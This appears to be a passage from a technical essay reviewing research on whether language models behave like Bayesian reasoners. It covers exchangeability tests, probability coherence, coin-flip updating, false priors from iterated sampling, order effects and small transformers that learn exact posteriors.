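Under Bayesian inference, each invented outcome can change the forecast, but the changes cancel out on average. A model that starts with a 0.7 probability of recovery and overreacts to an invented recovery might move to 0.8 after inventing a recovery and 0.6 after inventing a non-recovery. Weighted by the probability of each invention, the average is 0.74, so the model would have become more optimistic without any new data. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

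### Where the property held and where it failed

The researchers tested models released between 2020 and 2023: two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each model continued a record of results many times. They checked whether the average result stayed the same throughout the generated part, and whether the relation between two generated results depended on how far apart they were. A model failed if its statistics fell outside the range that a Bayesian predictor would produce 95% of the time.

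- The records in one experiment were 50 zeros and ones, like coin flips. Most models passed when they added 25 results. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed when the probability of a one was 0.3 or 0.5. Failures became more frequent when the models added 100 results.
- Another experiment used 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve. In the setting that Falck and colleagues report in most detail, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. In other settings, GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian predictions.
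- For the third, they wrote 80 patient records in words, each stating whether a patient had a symptom and a disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models for which they report results, both departed from the Bayesian range.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the models' uncertainty fell as they were given more data. It fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to that rate. GPT-3 also did better than its successors on the sequences of zeros and ones, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

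Long continuations are a hard test because a small chance of losing track of the task at each step adds up. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and made their checks robust to outliers. The failures on numbers and patient records occurred under these easier conditions.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the experiments show only that these models did not treat the records as exchangeable. Bayes' rule itself is an identity that holds for any model's text probabilities. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin changed halfway would also fail the test, but this defence works only if someone specifies that prior before seeing the results.

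### Probabilities that do not add up

Other researchers asked models to state probabilities directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 24 pairs of events, such as a day in England being rainy and being cold. They combined the answers into expressions that must equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

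None of the models was fully coherent. Their deviations followed a pattern also seen in people: they were close to zero when an expression had as many plus terms as minus terms, larger with one extra plus term, and about twice that size with two. Larger models were more coherent on average.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that Bayesian inference itself may cause this. In a theory called the Bayesian Sampler, a person imagines *N* cases, counts how often the event happens, and combines the count with a prior centred on 50%. For an event with an underlying probability θ, the average answer is

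(*N*θ + β) / (*N* + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. Take *N* = 8 and β = 1, and let the underlying probabilities in the expression above be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent. The answers become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the expression equals 0.10 instead of zero. The prior pulls every answer towards 50%, and an extra plus term leaves some of that pull uncancelled.

The theory also predicts that repeated answers to the same question vary most when they are near 50%, as the models' answers did. But a rival theory, in which people follow probability theory but misread some of the imagined cases, makes similar predictions. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the data do not show which theory is correct. They prefer the Bayesian theory because it is mathematically linked to next-word prediction, but that link assumes exchangeability, which they concede may not hold for tokens.

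Current models do much better on a related test. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short records from which they had to infer something hidden, such as whether a news source is careful. Separate conversations asked for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if the source is careful or careless. The answers should obey the law of total probability:

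P(claim) = P(careful) × P(claim | careful) + P(careless) × P(claim | careless)

If a model's answers to the last two kinds of question are 0.6 that the source is careful, and 0.9 for the claim if it is and 0.5 if it isn't, its direct answer should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and this calculated value in natural log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. He also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish persistent inconsistency from variation due to wording.

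| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The two gap columns use different kinds of average, so values can be compared only within a column. The persistent gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 were inconsistent by less than two percentage points on average.

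All seven models were nearly coherent on artificial problems that stated every number. Gaps were largest when the evidence was given in words and the claim combined several linked facts, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The models could reason before answering, so high coherence may show that they calculated well rather than that their underlying predictions are Bayesian.

Coherent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the correct probabilities by an average of 0.34, about four times its average inconsistency. Within every model, though, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors. This is partly automatic, since two answers that disagree cannot both be right.

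### Learning the bias of a coin

In coin-flip experiments, researchers can calculate the ideal forecast after every flip. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Some models also had no single token for "tails" and needed two. The preference for heads looks more like a prior over words than a belief about coins.

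Showing the models actual flips affected their forecasts more than stating the coin's bias. Three examples brought the forecasts noticeably closer to the true bias, although even 100 did not eliminate the error. To study how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the probability of heads dropped from 75% to 25% halfway through. The forecasts fitted a Bayesian rule modified to multiply the counts of earlier heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip.

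Ordinary Bayesian updating has a discount factor γ of 1. The fitted values ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. The discount has a large effect over a long sequence, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as slight. The weights of all past flips add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so even Mistral's forecast uses the equivalent of only about 11 flips, and Gemma's uses fewer than two.

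Discounting also makes the forecast depend on the order of the flips. Suppose γ is 0.5, close to the value for the untuned Gemma 2 2B, and the counts start at one head and one tail. After a head and then a tail, the forecast for heads is 37.5%. After a tail and then a head, it is 62.5%. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives 50% in both cases. Discounting old flips is sensible if a coin may change, as this one did, so the result does not show that the models would discount as heavily with a stable coin.

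*BayesBench* (2026) used coins with a fixed bias and showed models 100 flips, one per turn. If 75 of the flips are heads, a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias forecasts heads with a probability of 76/102, or about 75%. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%. Larger models therefore distinguished more clearly between coins with different biases, but their probabilities still did not match the Bayesian ones.

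### Priors from repeated sampling

In iterated in-context learning, each answer generates the data for the next question. This method reveals a model's prior only if the model draws its answers at random from a posterior. Cui and Yu (2024) found in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that under some conditions models choose almost deterministically, even at a temperature above zero. The models may give the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that best fits the data, without influence from a prior.

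Suppose a model always estimates a coin's probability of heads as the share of heads in the tosses it is shown. Given seven heads in ten tosses, it answers 0.7. The experimenter simulates ten tosses with that probability, gets perhaps eight heads, and shows them to the model, which answers 0.8. As the procedure repeats, the answer varies until all ten tosses land the same way, and then it stays at 0 or 1. The experimenter might conclude that the model has a prior under which every coin has two heads or two tails, although it has no prior.

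Cui and Yu call such a result a "false prior" and propose a way to tell whether choices are random or deterministic before interpreting the answers. In the example, the effect of the starting point also reveals the problem. A run that starts at 0.7 ends in all heads 70% of the time, whereas a true Bayesian sampler's results would eventually stop depending on the starting point. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from the model, because they had found sampling unreliable.

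### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate exchangeability and measure how much this worsens the models' predictions, in extra bits of loss compared with an ideal Bayesian. Averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same data removes part of this extra loss.

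If the ideal forecast is 0.7 and a model gives 0.8 for one order and 0.6 for another, its average forecast matches the ideal, but the individual forecasts have expected log losses about 0.04 and 0.03 bits higher than the ideal forecast's. For comparison, a fair coin flip carries one bit of information.

Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on sequences of 256 random symbols. They mixed each forecast with a 1% share of uniform guessing so that the loss could never be infinite. With two possible symbols, the excess loss in predicting the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

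After 256 symbols, however, a Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the observed frequency, so low loss at that point is weak evidence of Bayesian inference. The two differ more after only a few symbols. If a symbol has not yet appeared, its observed frequency is zero, but a Bayesian forecast still gives it some probability. After four symbols, the models' averaged forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the observed frequencies. They were about as close to the forecasts of another simple rule, which adds one to every count and is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior.

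The order effects come largely from how a transformer records each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers within each example, differences between orders fell about 21-fold in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's predictions became slightly worse.

The researchers also looked inside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B for the number of flips so far and the number of heads, which together determine a Bayesian's posterior for a coin's bias. Simple probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from the models' vectors. Copying the relevant part of one prompt's vector into another's at layer 24 of Qwen reproduced 88% of the difference between the two predictions, while copying a random part had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone because it shows that the model used the information.

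This reply supports only a weaker claim than the strict reading. A person who asks a model about a drug trial gets one answer based on one ordering of the data, not the average over all orderings. The symbol experiments also score predictions that follow a given record, whereas Falck and colleagues studied records that the models had extended themselves, a process in which small errors can build up.

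### Small transformers with exact posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, asked whether a transformer can perform Bayesian inference at all. There is a mathematical reason to expect that it can, because when training examples come from many hidden tasks, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss averages over the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability. But this result describes an ideal learner with unlimited data, and a real network may not reach that minimum loss.

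The researchers trained small transformers on artificial tasks with known posteriors and far too many variations to memorise. In one task, a hidden rule matched each of 20 inputs to a different output, which allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rules. After the model has seen 15 pairs, five outputs remain, and each should have a probability of 20%. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. A network of the same size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

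Another task required tracking a hidden state that changed at random among five possibilities and could be inferred only from noisy signals. The transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits at the length used in training. It rose to only 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long, so the network had learned an updating procedure that carried over beyond the training length.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without standard attention, on the same task. Its final vectors show how a network can represent a probability distribution. They formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and within each cluster they varied with the uncertainty of the correct posterior.

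These results show that transformers can learn exact Bayesian updating, but not that large language models use it. The small networks trained only on the tasks being tested, so no prior over words could interfere. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to eliminating hypotheses and tracking hidden states, which excludes choosing between arbitrary models of the data.

### What incoherence means for the as-if reading

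A model can break the rules of Bayesian inference and still make the mistakes that a text prior predicts, because the as-if reading requires only that the model can give a probable answer instead of the correct one when evidence for the correct one is weak. The coin-flip models, for example, were biased toward "heads" at first and lost that bias as evidence accumulated, even though they gave recent flips more weight than ordinary Bayesian inference would.

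Incoherence limits how precisely researchers can predict a model's errors by treating it as if it performed Bayesian inference. The derivation from a noisy likelihood adds the prior and the evidence on the log-odds scale. If the same evidence counts for more in one position or wording than in another, researchers cannot use a measurement from one prompt to calculate exactly how much evidence would overcome the prior in another. They may still be able to predict the direction of the errors, but not their number.

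Even perfect coherence would not show that a text prior causes errors. The small transformers were almost exactly Bayesian without any prior over words, and Potash did not vary how common the correct answers were as text. A coin-flip experiment could test for a text prior and Bayesian updating together by naming one side of the coin with a common word and the other with a rare one. A model with a text prior should favour the common word before any flips. If it also follows Bayes' rule with a fixed prior, the same flips should produce the same forecast in any order, and its initial preference should fade at a rate researchers can calculate in advance.
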